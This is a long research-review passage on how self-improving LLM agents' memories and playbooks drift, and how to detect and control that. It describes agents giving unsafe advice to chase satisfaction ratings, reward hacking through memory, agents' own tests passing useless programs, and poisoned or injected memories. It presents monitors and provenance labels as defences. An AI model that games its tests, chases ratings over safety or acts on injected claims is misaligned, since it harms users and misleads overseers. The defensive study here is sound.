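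The experiments covered three existing memory systems: Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and Memento, which retrieves past successes and failures. Each system's trustworthiness score was measured with an empty memory and again at the end, giving 24 comparisons across the two models and four subjects. The score fell in 18 comparisons and rose in six, with an average drop of 1.5 points. It fell in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen3-32B but only seven of 12 for GPT-5.2.

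The largest change was in tool use, where GPT-5.2's trustworthiness with ReasoningBank fell from 75.8% to 58.1%. Without that result, GPT-5.2's average would have risen slightly. In science, its score with Dynamic Cheatsheet rose from 71.4% to 78.2%. So harmless experience doesn't always make an agent less trustworthy, and the effect depends on the model, the subject and the memory system.

Averaged over both models and all four subjects, ReasoningBank agents scored 71.2% with an empty memory and 67.0% at the end, compared with 66.0% for a plain agent. The system's prompts probably made the agents more trustworthy before they stored anything, and the memories then removed most of that advantage.

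GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is the newest OpenAI model in these experiments. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also cover it, along with Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ten other models, in version 1.5 of their risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They conclude that reward hacking through memory persists at "non-negligible levels". But they observed agents on Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, and suggest that interacting there may not make agents less safe. Several of these researchers also worked on the misevolution paper, so the two results on reward hacking are not fully independent. Neither study covers the frontier models released later in 2026.

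### Memories that researchers wrote

An agent may need a long time to collect a strongly biased memory, so some researchers write one themselves. This shows how a model responds to such a memory, but not how often an agent would acquire it.

Shao and colleagues wrote memories for 40 cases, ten in each of four fields, and presented them in AgentNet's format. Each memory held three successes and three failures, along with success rates for the available actions. In one service case, the success rate was 99.5% for refunds and 2% for explaining the policy. The prompt defined success as a high satisfaction score. The table shows how many responses Gemini 2.5 Pro judged unsafe or inappropriate in one of three runs. Human judges disagreed with Gemini on at most two cases per model.

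| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

The main text gives a rate above 60% for top models including GPT-5 and Claude, but in this run GPT-5 reached only 35% and Claude 57.5%. With no memory, all seven models had an unsafe rate of zero. The no-memory prompt kept the same definition of success, so the instruction to seek high ratings didn't cause the behaviour by itself.

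Length was not controlled for, but it is an unlikely explanation here because the models cited the success rates as their reason. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a person with a gunshot wound to rest and breathe deeply, because recommending emergency care had a success rate of 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 recommended emergency care in a similar case and explained that safety mattered more than past ratings. Shao and colleagues suggest that obvious danger or crime triggers a model's safety training more strongly than an unnecessary refund does.

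*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on memories that mix sound and misleading entries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the entries, and people checked them. In 108 cases, the agent answers questions on subjects such as health, finance and privacy. In another 83, it uses tools and has records of earlier workflows, some of them unsafe. Each case has three rounds, and the agent's responses are added to its memory after each round. In some runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and criticises caution.

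The memories clearly made answers to the questions less safe. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27.3% of questions without memory and 67.0% with it, while Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 50.5% to 85.2%. The memories made almost no difference in the workflows. Qwen3-32B was unsafe in 78.3% of first-round cases without memory and 77.1% with it, and both rates reached 89.2% in the third round.

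Unsafe rates can rise from one round to the next without misevolution, because each round uses different questions. Even without memory, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate on the question cases rose from 50.5% in the first round to 66.7% in the third. Comparing runs within the same round avoids this problem. In the third round, biased feedback raised the average unsafe rate for the nine models from 75.2% to 85.5% on questions and from 84.3% to 90.1% on workflows.

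### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest safeguard to add is a warning in the prompt. Shao and colleagues told agents that their memories were for reference only and that they had to decide independently. SE-Agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%, and successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the cases with hand-written memories, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The warning did not visibly reduce performance, since SE-Agent still solved 60% of 50 software problems, but this test could have missed a small drop. Liu and colleagues, however, describe the protection from such reminders as superficial.

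Another approach is to store refusals. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the memories of agents that also learned from harmless ones. For GPT-4o, records of carrying out the harmful tasks made the agent less safe, while records of refusing them largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour. Mixing both kinds of record also helped. But with refusals in memory, the agent completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it started refusing them too. An agent learns little from an example of a refusal that doesn't make clear what was wrong with the request.

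Xie and colleagues compared a safety prompt with a tool that lets the agent correct misleading memories before it answers. For questions, the agent could also search the web, which may explain part of the improvement there. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses in the third round.

| Safeguard | Questions | Questions, biased feedback | Workflows | Workflows, biased feedback |
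|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 90.1 |
| Safety prompt | 54.5 | 69.6 | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| Correction tool | 35.4 | 49.9 | 75.7 | 81.9 |

The correction tool did best in every column, but it could also make a model less safe. Xie and colleagues repeated the workflow test on two Qwen models with A-MEM, which organises memories in a more structured way. Without a safeguard, both models were safer with A-MEM than with no memory. Adding the correction tool raised Qwen3-32B's third-round unsafe rate from 72.3% to 84.3%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the tool still improves safety under A-MEM, which is true for the questions but mostly not for the workflows. The benchmark doesn't measure task success or refusals of harmless requests, so it is unknown whether the tool worsens either.

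Cheng and colleagues did measure task success when they compared three safeguards: a prompt that adds reflection on safety when ReasoningBank stores a lesson, an external guard that checks the agent's behaviour, and their own system, TAME. The results are averages over both models, with each subject or task set weighted equally.

| System | Task success (%) | Trustworthiness, empty memory (%) | Trustworthiness at the end (%) |
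|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 69.7 | 66.0 | not applicable |
| ReasoningBank | 77.1 | 71.2 | 67.0 |
| ReasoningBank with safety prompt | 76.5 | 71.1 | 67.4 |
| ReasoningBank with guard | 74.3 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| TAME | 79.2 | 73.5 | 72.4 |

The safety prompt barely helped. The guard left trustworthiness slightly higher than TAME did, but it lowered ReasoningBank's task success by 2.8 points on average, and by 12.5 points for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. TAME offers the best balance of trustworthiness and task success in this comparison, although on tool tasks with GPT-5.2 it scored 44.0%, below the plain agent's 48.6%.

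TAME attaches two things to each memory: a written warning about possible risks and a score Q for how useful the memory has been. After each task, a model estimates how much the memory contributed to the result, and the software updates the score:

Q(t+1) = Q(t) + α c(t) ( r_task(t) − Q(t) )

Here c is the estimated contribution, from 0 to 1, and r_task is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A memory's score Q starts at 0.5 and the learning rate α is 0.2, so full credit for a success raises the score to 0.6. The software retrieves the highest-scoring memories among those similar enough to the new task.

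This formula doesn't include safety. In the shop example, the late refund earned a good rating, so its score would rise and the agent would see it more often. Only the written warning would discourage the agent from repeating it. When Cheng and colleagues removed the warnings in the science tests with GPT-5.2, trustworthiness fell from 80.9% to 80.2% after the first set of tasks and was unchanged at 80.7% after the second. The warnings may matter more where success and safety conflict, as they do when a customer rates a refund, but the science tests don't show this.

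## Detecting drift

Researchers found much of the harm described so far by running the same agent with and without its memory. Playbook maintainers can also use checks that require fewer resources but provide weaker evidence. The table lists five kinds of check, starting with the weakest.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the changes | Two versions of the text | Added, removed and reworded entries | Whether a change helps or harms |
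| Scoring the text | The current text and a list of criteria | A score for each criterion | Clear advice that is wrong |
| Re-running solved tasks | Old tasks, with the old and new versions | Tasks the agent no longer solves | Faults that both versions share |
| Comparing with no playbook | Held-out tasks, with and without the playbook | The net effect of the whole text | Which entries are responsible |
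| Including parts at random | Practice tasks, each with a random part of the playbook | The average effect of each part | Small effects and single bad entries |

The last three checks run the agent, so they need tasks with a reliable score and detect only changes that affect that score. If the score counts accepted invitations, these checks will not detect that the calendar agent keeps moving other people's meetings. Unsafe behaviour therefore needs separate periodic tests.

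### Reading the changes between versions

Software can compare two versions of a playbook line by line. Suppose an update to the calendar agent's playbook produces this list, where a minus sign marks removed text and a plus sign marks new text:

```
- Before proposing a time to someone outside London, look up their time
-   zone in the staff directory and stay within their working hours.
+ Check time zones before proposing a time.
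+ Always include a one-line agenda in the invitation.
```

A reader can see at once that the update dropped the staff directory and the working hours. Software can catch some losses without a reader. A rule blocking any update that removed more than half of the text would have prevented the collapse of Dynamic Cheatsheet's AppWorld memory. Gradual losses are easier to spot by comparing the current version with a much older one, because each update changes so little.

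The line about agendas is harder to judge because the list contains no evidence of its effect. It might help invitees prepare, or it might lead the agent to invent an agenda when it has no information about the meeting's purpose. When a playbook only grows, as with the released version of ACE, every change is an addition of this kind.

### Scoring the quality of the text

In *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, Bousetouane (2026) tested whether a quality score for an agent's context predicts how the agent behaves. Language-model jurors score the context from 0 to 10 on seven criteria: a clear role, rules on what to refuse, consistent instructions, well-described tools, enough evidence for the claims the agent must make, protection against instructions hidden in outside text, and efficient use of tokens. The overall score is normally the plain average of these scores.

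The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and handled customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting. Each worked with a poor, structured or hardened context. The structured context had clear roles, tools and evidence, and the hardened one added refusal rules, confirmation steps and other safeguards. Jurors also scored the agents' behaviour in 300 conversations of 25 turns each, without using the context score.

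| Average score | Poor | Structured | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context quality | 4.37 | 8.08 | 8.68 |
| Behaviour overall | 3.15 | 5.49 | 5.16 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.95 | 4.80 |
| Critical failures per conversation | 4.11 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

Bousetouane paired the criteria with the behaviour they should affect and found correlations of 0.40 to 0.63. The strongest was between the evidence in the context and the agent's resistance to inventing facts. But the three contexts differed in nearly every respect, so almost any criterion would correlate with almost any behaviour. The paper doesn't report the other pairings, such as whether clear tool descriptions predict resistance to inventing facts just as well. The results show that the score can distinguish a bad context from a decent one, but not that each criterion predicts its own kind of failure.

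From the structured context to the hardened one, quality rose but every measure of behaviour in the table got slightly worse. Bousetouane attributes the decline to the safeguards making the agents more cautious. The differences are small and have no error bars, so they may be due to chance. Still, successive versions of a playbook usually differ by a few entries, so they resemble this pair of contexts more than the poor and structured pair. The study did not test a playbook that changed over time. Language models scored both the contexts and the behaviour, so shared biases could have raised the correlations. Bousetouane is also affiliated with the project that makes the scoring software.

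A quality score could catch contradictory entries or a missing tool description. It would be much less likely to catch the AppWorld rule about always passing an answer to complete_task, because that rule is clear, specific and precise about how to use a tool.

### Re-running tasks the agent once solved

An agent that solved a task with last month's playbook but fails it with today's may have lost a skill, or it may have been lucky the first time, as GPT-5.4 probably was with some of the 19 puzzles in the consolidation study. To tell which, the tester has to rerun the old playbook on the same tasks, as many times as the new one.

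Even then, a small set of tasks gives noisy results. Suppose both versions solve each of 20 tasks 80% of the time. In a single comparison, the new version will solve at least three fewer tasks than the old one about one time in six, even though it is no worse. Repeating each task several times reduces this noise.

This check also can't detect a fault that was already in the old version. If both playbooks contain the complete_task rule, the agent will do equally badly with each. A set of old successes also can't show whether the agent has become worse at tasks it never solved or encountered.

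### Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent that revises its own playbook could also write the tests for it. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied this arrangement with programs instead of playbooks. Seven language models each spent ten rounds improving a program that plays an Atari game, and could rewrite the program's tests at the same time. The researchers then tested the final programs in hidden games where the controls behaved differently, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action.

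In all 35 combinations of model and game, the agent's own tests gave the final program at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the programs scored lower than random play. GPT-5.5's tests gave perfect scores in all five games, yet its Pong program lost every point and its Seaquest program scored nothing. Six of the 15 failures were in Pong, where random play also loses almost every point, so those programs were useless but hardly worse than random. Part of the gap between test scores and game scores comes from the altered controls, which the agents didn't know about and so couldn't test. A deployed agent has the same difficulty with conditions that its tests leave out.

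Some agents never found a good strategy, while others found one and then lost it, which is more like playbook drift. In one run of the game Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program scored 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, though it passed nearly all of its own tests throughout.

Restricting how the agents could change the tests didn't reliably help. Guo and colleagues tried accepting only changes that made the tests stricter and, separately, requiring each program to beat a trivial one. With either rule, four of six models ended with a lower average Breakout score than without it. A stricter test doesn't help if it checks the wrong thing, and a program can beat a trivial one while being much worse than its predecessor.

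Guo and colleagues also give a general limit on what an agent can learn from evidence of this kind. Let α be the probability of rejecting a version that is no worse than the old one, and β the probability of accepting a version that is worse. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any observable event's probability between the two cases. Suppose an agent sees only whether its tests pass, and they pass after 95% of good updates and 90% of bad ones. TV is then 0.05. If the agent accepts every version that passes, it rejects 5% of the good updates and accepts 90% of the bad ones, and these error rates add up to 0.95, the minimum possible. The agent can't lower this total by reasoning more about the same test result, so it needs evidence that differs more between good and bad updates.

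To get such evidence, the researchers ran the old and new programs in another set of hidden games and kept the old one if the new one was clearly worse. With the same number of proposed programs for each method, four models averaged 7.7 points in Breakout without a check, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to keep the old version, and 15.4 when the hidden games decided. Most of the gain in this small comparison therefore came from being able to return to the old version. In the larger experiment, which did not match the number of proposals, the hidden games had a much bigger advantage over the agent's own tests. With Gemini 3 Flash, for example, the final score was 30.0 with the hidden games and 13.4 with the agent's tests.

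A check on hidden games can also rank two versions wrongly. In one case, a new program raised the score on the check from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the final evaluation from 17.6 to 13.8. Any fixed set of re-run tasks has this risk because it is only a sample of the work the agent will do.

### Comparing with no playbook on held-out tasks

Running the agent on held-out tasks with and without the playbook measures what the playbook currently contributes. Unlike a comparison between two versions, this test can reveal harm that has been there from the start. Repeating it over time also separates changes in the playbook's contribution from changes elsewhere. Suppose the calendar agent's success rate rises from 60% to 70% after its owner switches to a newer model. If the new model succeeds 78% of the time without the playbook, the playbook is now lowering the success rate by 8 percentage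 points.

A single score can't show which entries are responsible for it, and a playbook may have a net effect of zero because its useful and harmful entries cancel out. One good result is also weak evidence of how the next playbook will perform, since separate growth runs can differ by 50 points.

The held-out tasks have to resemble the agent's real work. Pham and colleagues chose among playbooks using one set of practice tasks and evaluated the choice on another. In a typical setting, the two sets ranked the options similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.89. On AppWorld, however, the practice tasks came from a different part of the benchmark than the evaluation tasks. A Dynamic Cheatsheet memory for Gemma beat having no playbook on the practice tasks but scored 63.5 in the evaluation, against 70.6 without it. Most of these failures disappeared when they chose among the playbooks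 using tasks from the evaluation set that they did not use for scoring.

### Including parts of the playbook at random

To find out which part of a playbook causes harm, Pham and colleagues run a randomized experiment on practice tasks:

1. Software groups lessons with similar embeddings into eight blocks, so that each block covers roughly one topic.
2. Before every practice episode, it decides separately for each block, with probability one half, whether to include it in the prompt.
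3. The agent attempts the task, and the software records the score and the blocks that were present.
4. The estimated effect of a block is the mean score of the episodes that included it minus the mean score of those that didn't.

Choosing at random when to use a lesson matters because an agent that decides for itself may use the lesson mostly on hard tasks. Its success rate would then be lower with the lesson than without it, even if the lesson helped.

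The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. To see why, let V(T) be the mean score when the prompt contains a set of blocks T, and let j be the block in question. The other seven blocks can form 2⁷ = 128 different sets. Since the choices are independent, each of these sets is equally likely whether or not j is present. The expected scores y are therefore

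E[ y | j included ] = (1/128) Σ V(T ∪ {j})

E[ y | j left out ] = (1/128) Σ V(T)

where both sums run over the 128 sets. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

θ(j) = (1/128) Σ [ V(T ∪ {j}) − V(T) ]

This is block j's Banzhaf value, the average change from adding it to every possible selection of the other blocks. The derivation doesn't assume that the blocks' effects are additive, but the average needs careful interpretation when they aren't.

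In this invented example, the calendar agent's playbook has two blocks. Block A tells the agent to convert times to the invitee's time zone before it searches for a slot, and block B tells it to convert them afterwards. Either block works alone, but an agent that follows both converts the times twice and offers the wrong one.

| Blocks in the prompt | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60 |
| A only | 70 |
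| B only | 70 |
| Both | 50 |

Adding A gains 10 points when B is absent and loses 20 when B is present, so its Banzhaf value is −5. The same is true of B. Both look harmful, although keeping either one alone would be better than keeping neither. A block's average effect therefore doesn't show what it contributes to a particular combination. With eight blocks, only one episode in 256 includes them all, so the complete playbook still needs a separate test.

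### How small an effect the experiment can find

With n episodes, about n/2 include a given block and n/2 don't. If σ is the standard deviation of the score after allowing for the difficulty of each task, each of the two means has a variance of σ²/(n/2). The variance of their difference is the sum:

Var ≈ 2σ²/n + 2σ²/n = 4σ²/n

For a pass-or-fail score, σ is at most 0.5. At that maximum, with n = 400, the standard error is √(4 × 0.25 / 400) = 0.05, or five percentage points. A block that lowers the pass rate by two points would be indistinguishable from a harmless one, and a standard significance test would miss even a ten-point drop about half the time. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 10,000 episodes.

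If each of eight blocks lowers the score by two points and the effects add up, the whole playbook lowers it by 16. A comparison with no playbook could detect that loss, even though the randomized experiment couldn't attribute it to any single block.

The formula doesn't include the number of blocks, because each episode provides evidence about all of them. Leaving out one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many episodes for the same precision. Each lesson could be its own block without changing the formula, but a single lesson usually has too small an effect to measure. Grouping lessons makes the effects larger, but it can hide a bad lesson among good ones.

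Pham and colleagues used 684 practice episodes per playbook on AppWorld, more than the 450 attempts needed to write the playbook, and 600 on the other benchmarks. These sample sizes give a standard error of about four points in the worst case. They estimate all eight effects together with a regression that adjusts for task difficulty, which reduces the noise and probably explains how they could identify one harmful block with an estimated effect of only −4.3 points.

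### The accuracy of the agent's own tags

Measured effects provide a check on ACE's helpful and harmful tags. Over 81 blocks, Pham and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.21 between the number of helpful tags and the measured effect, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Noise in the measurements lowers this figure, so the true relation may be stronger. But the tags were badly wrong about some of the most harmful blocks. The table lists every block that the researchers identified as harmful in four playbooks that made the agent worse. The AppWorld playbooks came from pass-or-fail feedback.

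| Model and benchmark | Effect of block (points) | Helpful tags | Harmful tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld | −31.8 | 457 | 10 |
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld | −12.9 | 701 | 141 |
| Gemma, AppWorld | −24.0 | 710 | 0 |
| Gemma, AppWorld | −16.6 | 686 | 0 |
| Gemma, AppWorld | −6.5 | 967 | 2 |
| Qwen 9B, AppWorld | −5.2 | 271 | 920 |
| Qwen 9B, AppWorld | −4.3 | 102 | 50 |
| Qwen 9B, WebShop | −12.8 | 133 | 586 |
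| Qwen 9B, WebShop | −6.9 | 116 | 25 |

The first row shows the block with the complete_task rule. The agent succeeded on 25.0% of all practice tasks with this block in the prompt and 53.9% without it. The Reflector couldn't detect this loss because it never received the same episodes without the rule.

The smallest model's tags were more accurate, at least for two of its four harmful blocks. But two-thirds of the lessons in the block with 920 harmful tags still ranked in the top half of the playbook by helpful tags. Selecting lessons by their tags is therefore a poor way to remove harm. When Pham and colleagues used the tags to cut the four playbooks to 40% of their length, the agent still scored more than five points lower with three of them than with no playbook.

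A randomized experiment doesn't help if the agent also judges the outcome. An experiment on AppWorld replaced the real test result with a model's opinion of whether the agent had reached its goal. The lessons selected this way did not improve the agent for either Qwen model with pass-or-fail feedback, even with several different prompts and a judge from another model. Random inclusion shows which blocks change the score, so if the judge rewards unnecessary answers, the experiment will favour the blocks that produce them.

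### Monitors for agents in use

A deployed agent can't repeat every task with different parts of its memory removed, so Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, train a small model to predict which memory would change the outcome. They use "memory drift" for any misleading or malicious memory that diverts an agent, and they tested their monitor on memories planted by attackers.

To get training examples, the researchers return a recorded task to the moment before an action. They let the agent continue once with its original memories and once after a language model has rewritten a single memory to remove suspicious content. They do this three times for each memory and use the majority result to determine whether the rewrite changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack from succeeding, removed a policy violation, or made a failed task succeed. A version of Qwen2.5-7B then learns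 to predict these four effects from the task, the history and the memories, without seeing what happens next. In use, the monitor flags a memory if any of the four predicted probabilities exceeds a set threshold.

The comparison with general-purpose models also shows how well a strong model can find harmful memories by reading them. The table gives the share of harmful memories each method found when its threshold was set to flag 10% of the harmless ones. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and Claude Opus 5 received a few worked examples.

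| Attack benchmark | Harmful memories (%) | Found by Claude Opus 5 (%) | Found by DriftGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4 | 53.2 | 66.8 |
| AgentPoison | 10.6 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| MPBench | 4.1 | 39.8 | 55.2 |

DriftGuard did better on all three, but it would still raise many false alarms. Of 1,000 memories in MPBench, about 41 are harmful. The monitor would find 23 of them and also flag about 96 harmless ones, so only one alarm in five would be correct. Software could correct the flagged memories automatically, but a person would soon tire of checking them.

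The situation in which the agent retrieves a memory also matters. On AgentPoison, DriftGuard ranked a randomly chosen harmful memory above a harmless one 94% of the time, but this fell to 86% when Pan and colleagues removed the record of what the agent had done so far. The same text can be harmless at one step of a task and dangerous at another, which limits what you can learn from reading a playbook alone.

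These results may not apply to lessons that an agent distorts on its own. The training and test cases came from the same attack benchmarks, and a planted payment address changes an agent's behaviour more abruptly than a slightly overgeneral rule does. Changing one memory at a time is also a weak test for mistakes repeated across entries. If two entries give the same bad advice and either is enough to cause a failure, rewriting only one doesn't prevent the failure, so both appear harmless. Including entries at random would detect part of the harm, because each entry would sometimes appear without the other.

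By contrast, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a measure of gradual drift but don't test it. Their example is a user who likes mildly spicy food. Repeated summaries turn this into a love of very spicy food, and the agent eventually suggests wings made with ghost peppers. To detect such changes, they would keep an unaltered log of the original observations and calculate

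δ = 1 − sim( E(M), E(K) )

Here M is the current memory, K is the log, E turns a text into an embedding, and sim is cosine similarity. When the embeddings of M and K point in the same direction, sim is 1 and δ is 0. As the memory moves away from the log, δ increases.

The measure takes little enough computation to run after every update, but it could miss real drift or flag a good lesson. "Offer afternoon slots" and "never offer afternoon slots" may have similar embeddings despite being opposite instructions, while a good general lesson may differ a great deal from the episodes behind it. Lam and colleagues also say that a monitor needs to distinguish drift from a legitimate change, such as a user moving house, and call this an open problem. They suggest testing their approach on long conversations with known facts. A useful test for a playbook would also need lessons that the agent's own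 updates had made worse, with the effects of those lessons measured in advance.

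## Controlling what is stored and used

An owner can control a lesson before the agent writes it, when software saves it, when the agent reads it, and after it has caused trouble. Researchers have compared results with and without some of these controls, while others rest mainly on engineering advice.

| Point | Control | Comparative evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before storage | Keep raw episodes and condense by choice | Yes, mainly on grid puzzles |
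| Before storage | Label entries by source | Yes, for unauthorised actions |
| At storage | Reject revisions that lower held-out success | Yes, for finished playbooks |
| At storage | Keep separate playbooks for separate tasks | Only as part of a larger system |
| At storage | Merge and delete entries | Yes, in single runs with a small model |
| At use | Serve whatever tests best | Yes, in 19 settings |
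| After use | Restore an earlier version | One small experiment on game programs |
| After use | Rebuild lessons from raw records | Indirect |
| After use | Human review | Engineering advice only |

### Keeping episodes and condensing by choice

In the consolidation study, Zhang and colleagues gave the model two stores, one for raw episodes with their solutions and one for lessons. The design follows a theory of human memory in which a fast system keeps individual experiences and a slow one extracts general knowledge from them. They compared three rules on ARC-AGI Stream:

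- **Forced:** the model must turn every new batch into lessons, and no episodes carry over to the next round.
- **Optional:** the model can keep an episode, delete it or condense it.
- **Disabled:** the model can keep or delete episodes but can't write lessons.

The paper's abstract reports that optional condensing doubled accuracy compared with forced condensing. For the 400-step runs, the main text reports only that the optional rule "generally outperforms" the forced one with both models tested. Disabling lessons worked at least as well as leaving them optional. When the researchers removed the episodes and left only the lessons, accuracy fell to the same level as with no memory. When condensing was optional, the model quickly filled the episode store, whether it had room for 50 or 100, and wrote few lessons.

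The forced rule makes the model write lessons and removes its episodes. Since the lessons alone were no better than an empty memory, losing the episodes probably causes much of the harm. Giving the model a choice is not a complete safeguard, because coding agents with full control over their memory still declined after an early peak.

An agent that keeps every episode has a record that grows for as long as it works, and Zhang and colleagues argue that raw episodes are harder to recombine for new tasks than general lessons are. Keeping fewer episodes had mixed results. On AppWorld, agents averaged 55.3 with all the episodes, 52.0 with a sample of 64, and 54.5 when a model decided batch by batch which to keep. Those differences could be noise. On ALFWorld, the averages were 87.7, 86.0 and 79.7, so letting the model choose lowered the average by eight points.

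An agent's software can archive every episode and put only a sample, or the lessons, in the prompt. This limits how much the agent has to read for each task, but the archive still needs protection. A calendar agent's records, for example, would include other people's private appointments.

### Labels for the source of an entry

Untrusted input, such as an email or a web page, can reach the store through ordinary updates. Suppose a supplier writes to the calendar agent that the manager prefers to meet at the supplier's office. The agent condenses the day's messages into the entry "The manager prefers to meet at the supplier's office" and books the next meeting there. The manager never said this, but the entry doesn't record that the claim came from the supplier.

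Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this "authority collapse". The memory keeps a claim but loses the limits that its source placed on its use. They define the error as

U(m) ⊄ P(ℓ)

Here U(m) is the set of uses that the wording of memory m implies, and P(ℓ) is the set that its correct label ℓ permits. The error occurs when the wording implies at least one use that the label doesn't permit. There are three labels:

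- **Authorised** entries can support facts about the user, preferences, decisions and instructions.
- **Attested** entries record what a trusted source reported, but they don't establish what the user wants. A calendar can attest that a slot is free without showing that the manager wants to meet then.
- **Unendorsed** entries are background information, and the agent needs the user's approval before taking a protected action because of them.

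Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of customer-service histories to measure the problem. In one history of each pair, the user states a claim, while in the other the claim comes only from another source and the user never adopts it. Seven models then wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from the memory systems Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta.

In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model gave at least one claim more authority than its source allowed. The exception, GPT-5.5 with one of the Mem0 instructions, stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models stored 26.0% of these claims and gave too much authority to 17.8%, which is over two-thirds of those they stored. The researchers ran the instructions in a common test setup rather than in the products themselves, so users of the products may see different rates.

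More detailed instructions removed most of the errors. When the model was told to store the claim, it gave 55.8% of unauthorised claims too much authority. When it was also told to preserve who made the claim, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed, the rate fell to 9.9%, and the model still stored almost as many claims.

Labels saved alongside the text worked even better. In a test of the whole process, a model identified the message supporting each memory, and software assigned a label based on who sent that message. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on legitimate tasks went from 39.7% to 40.0%. However, the benchmark's correct labels follow the same rule about senders that the software used. Real messages are less clear-cut, as when a manager forwards a supplier's proposal without making clear whether to accept it.

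Most playbook entries are the agent's own conclusions, so an agent that trusted only its owner's statements would have few entries to use. Labels can instead restrict which actions the agent takes on the basis of an entry, without restricting its use of entries as advice. The agent can look up a time zone without permission, but it should ask the manager before acting on an entry about moving the manager's one-to-one meetings, unless the manager wrote or approved that entry. Labels can't show whether a lesson is correct.

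### Accepting a revision only if success holds up

According to Pham and colleagues, RSEA, a 2026 system by Michael Nguyen and others, accepts a rewritten memory only if success on held-out tasks does not drop. Like GEPA's validation check, this rule can reject a collapsed text only if the lost lessons matter for those tasks.

The rule protects better against worse playbooks when there are more held-out tasks. Suppose the old playbook succeeds on 70% of tasks in the long run and the new one on 65%. If the agent tries 50 tasks once with each playbook, the rule will accept the worse one about one time in three. With 500 tasks, it will accept it about one time in 20. The rule also rejects good revisions, and with 50 tasks it would reject nearly half of all revisions that make no difference to success.

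Small declines can also add up. If tests compare each version only with the one before it, five updates that each lose two points could all pass and leave the playbook ten points worse. Comparing each new version with the best earlier one, and with the model using no playbook, makes this less likely but requires more test runs.

Pham and colleagues tested the rule on finished playbooks, using practice tasks to decide whether to give the agent a playbook. Across 19 combinations of memory system, model, benchmark and feedback, agents averaged 55.5 when they always used the playbook, 54.1 when they never did, and 62.1 when the choice was based on results from the practice tasks. This is good evidence for checking a playbook before using it, but weaker evidence for checking every revision of a live playbook, because the same held-out tasks would have to be reused many times and the playbook could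 gradually overfit to them.

### Separate playbooks for separate tasks

Lessons for one kind of task can mislead an agent on another. RIZZ, a system that Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *RIZZ*, describe, therefore divides the memory into branches and handles each task as follows:

1. A model labels the task by function and subject, such as "book meeting" and "external client".
2. Software looks for a branch with a matching or very similar label, and opens a new one if it finds none.
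3. The agent receives successful examples, rules and common mistakes, within a limit of 64,000 tokens. Examples and rules can come from other branches, but mistakes come only from the task's own branch, because a warning that holds for one kind of task may be wrong for another.
4. A checking program scores the answer. The software stores the attempt as an example only if the score is high enough, and it can record a failure as a common mistake.
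5. From time to time, the software merges branches that overlap and removes those that are out of date and of little use.

Goel and colleagues tested RIZZ with Claude Haiku 4.5 on StreamBench, a stream of tasks with feedback; TRACE, a series of very different tasks; and LongMemEval-S, which tests recall of long conversations. Scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | No memory | ACE | A-MEM | RIZZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
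| StreamBench | 60.1 | 17.2 | 62.3 | 63.4 |
| TRACE | 63.7 | 4.7 | 63.0 | 70.6 |
| LongMemEval-S | 20.2 | 8.2 | 32.2 | 48.4 |
| τ-bench | 35.2 | 37.0 | 30.3 | 40.0 |

ACE's very low scores are weak evidence about the quality of its lessons. Its playbook grew past 130,000 tokens on StreamBench and past the model's 200,000-token limit on TRACE, which made long tasks fail outright. A cap on the playbook's length might have prevented these failures. On τ-bench, ACE stayed within the limit. The percentages there are consistent with a test of 165 tasks, in which RIZZ solved five more than ACE and eight more than the agent without memory. These margins are too small to establish a difference.

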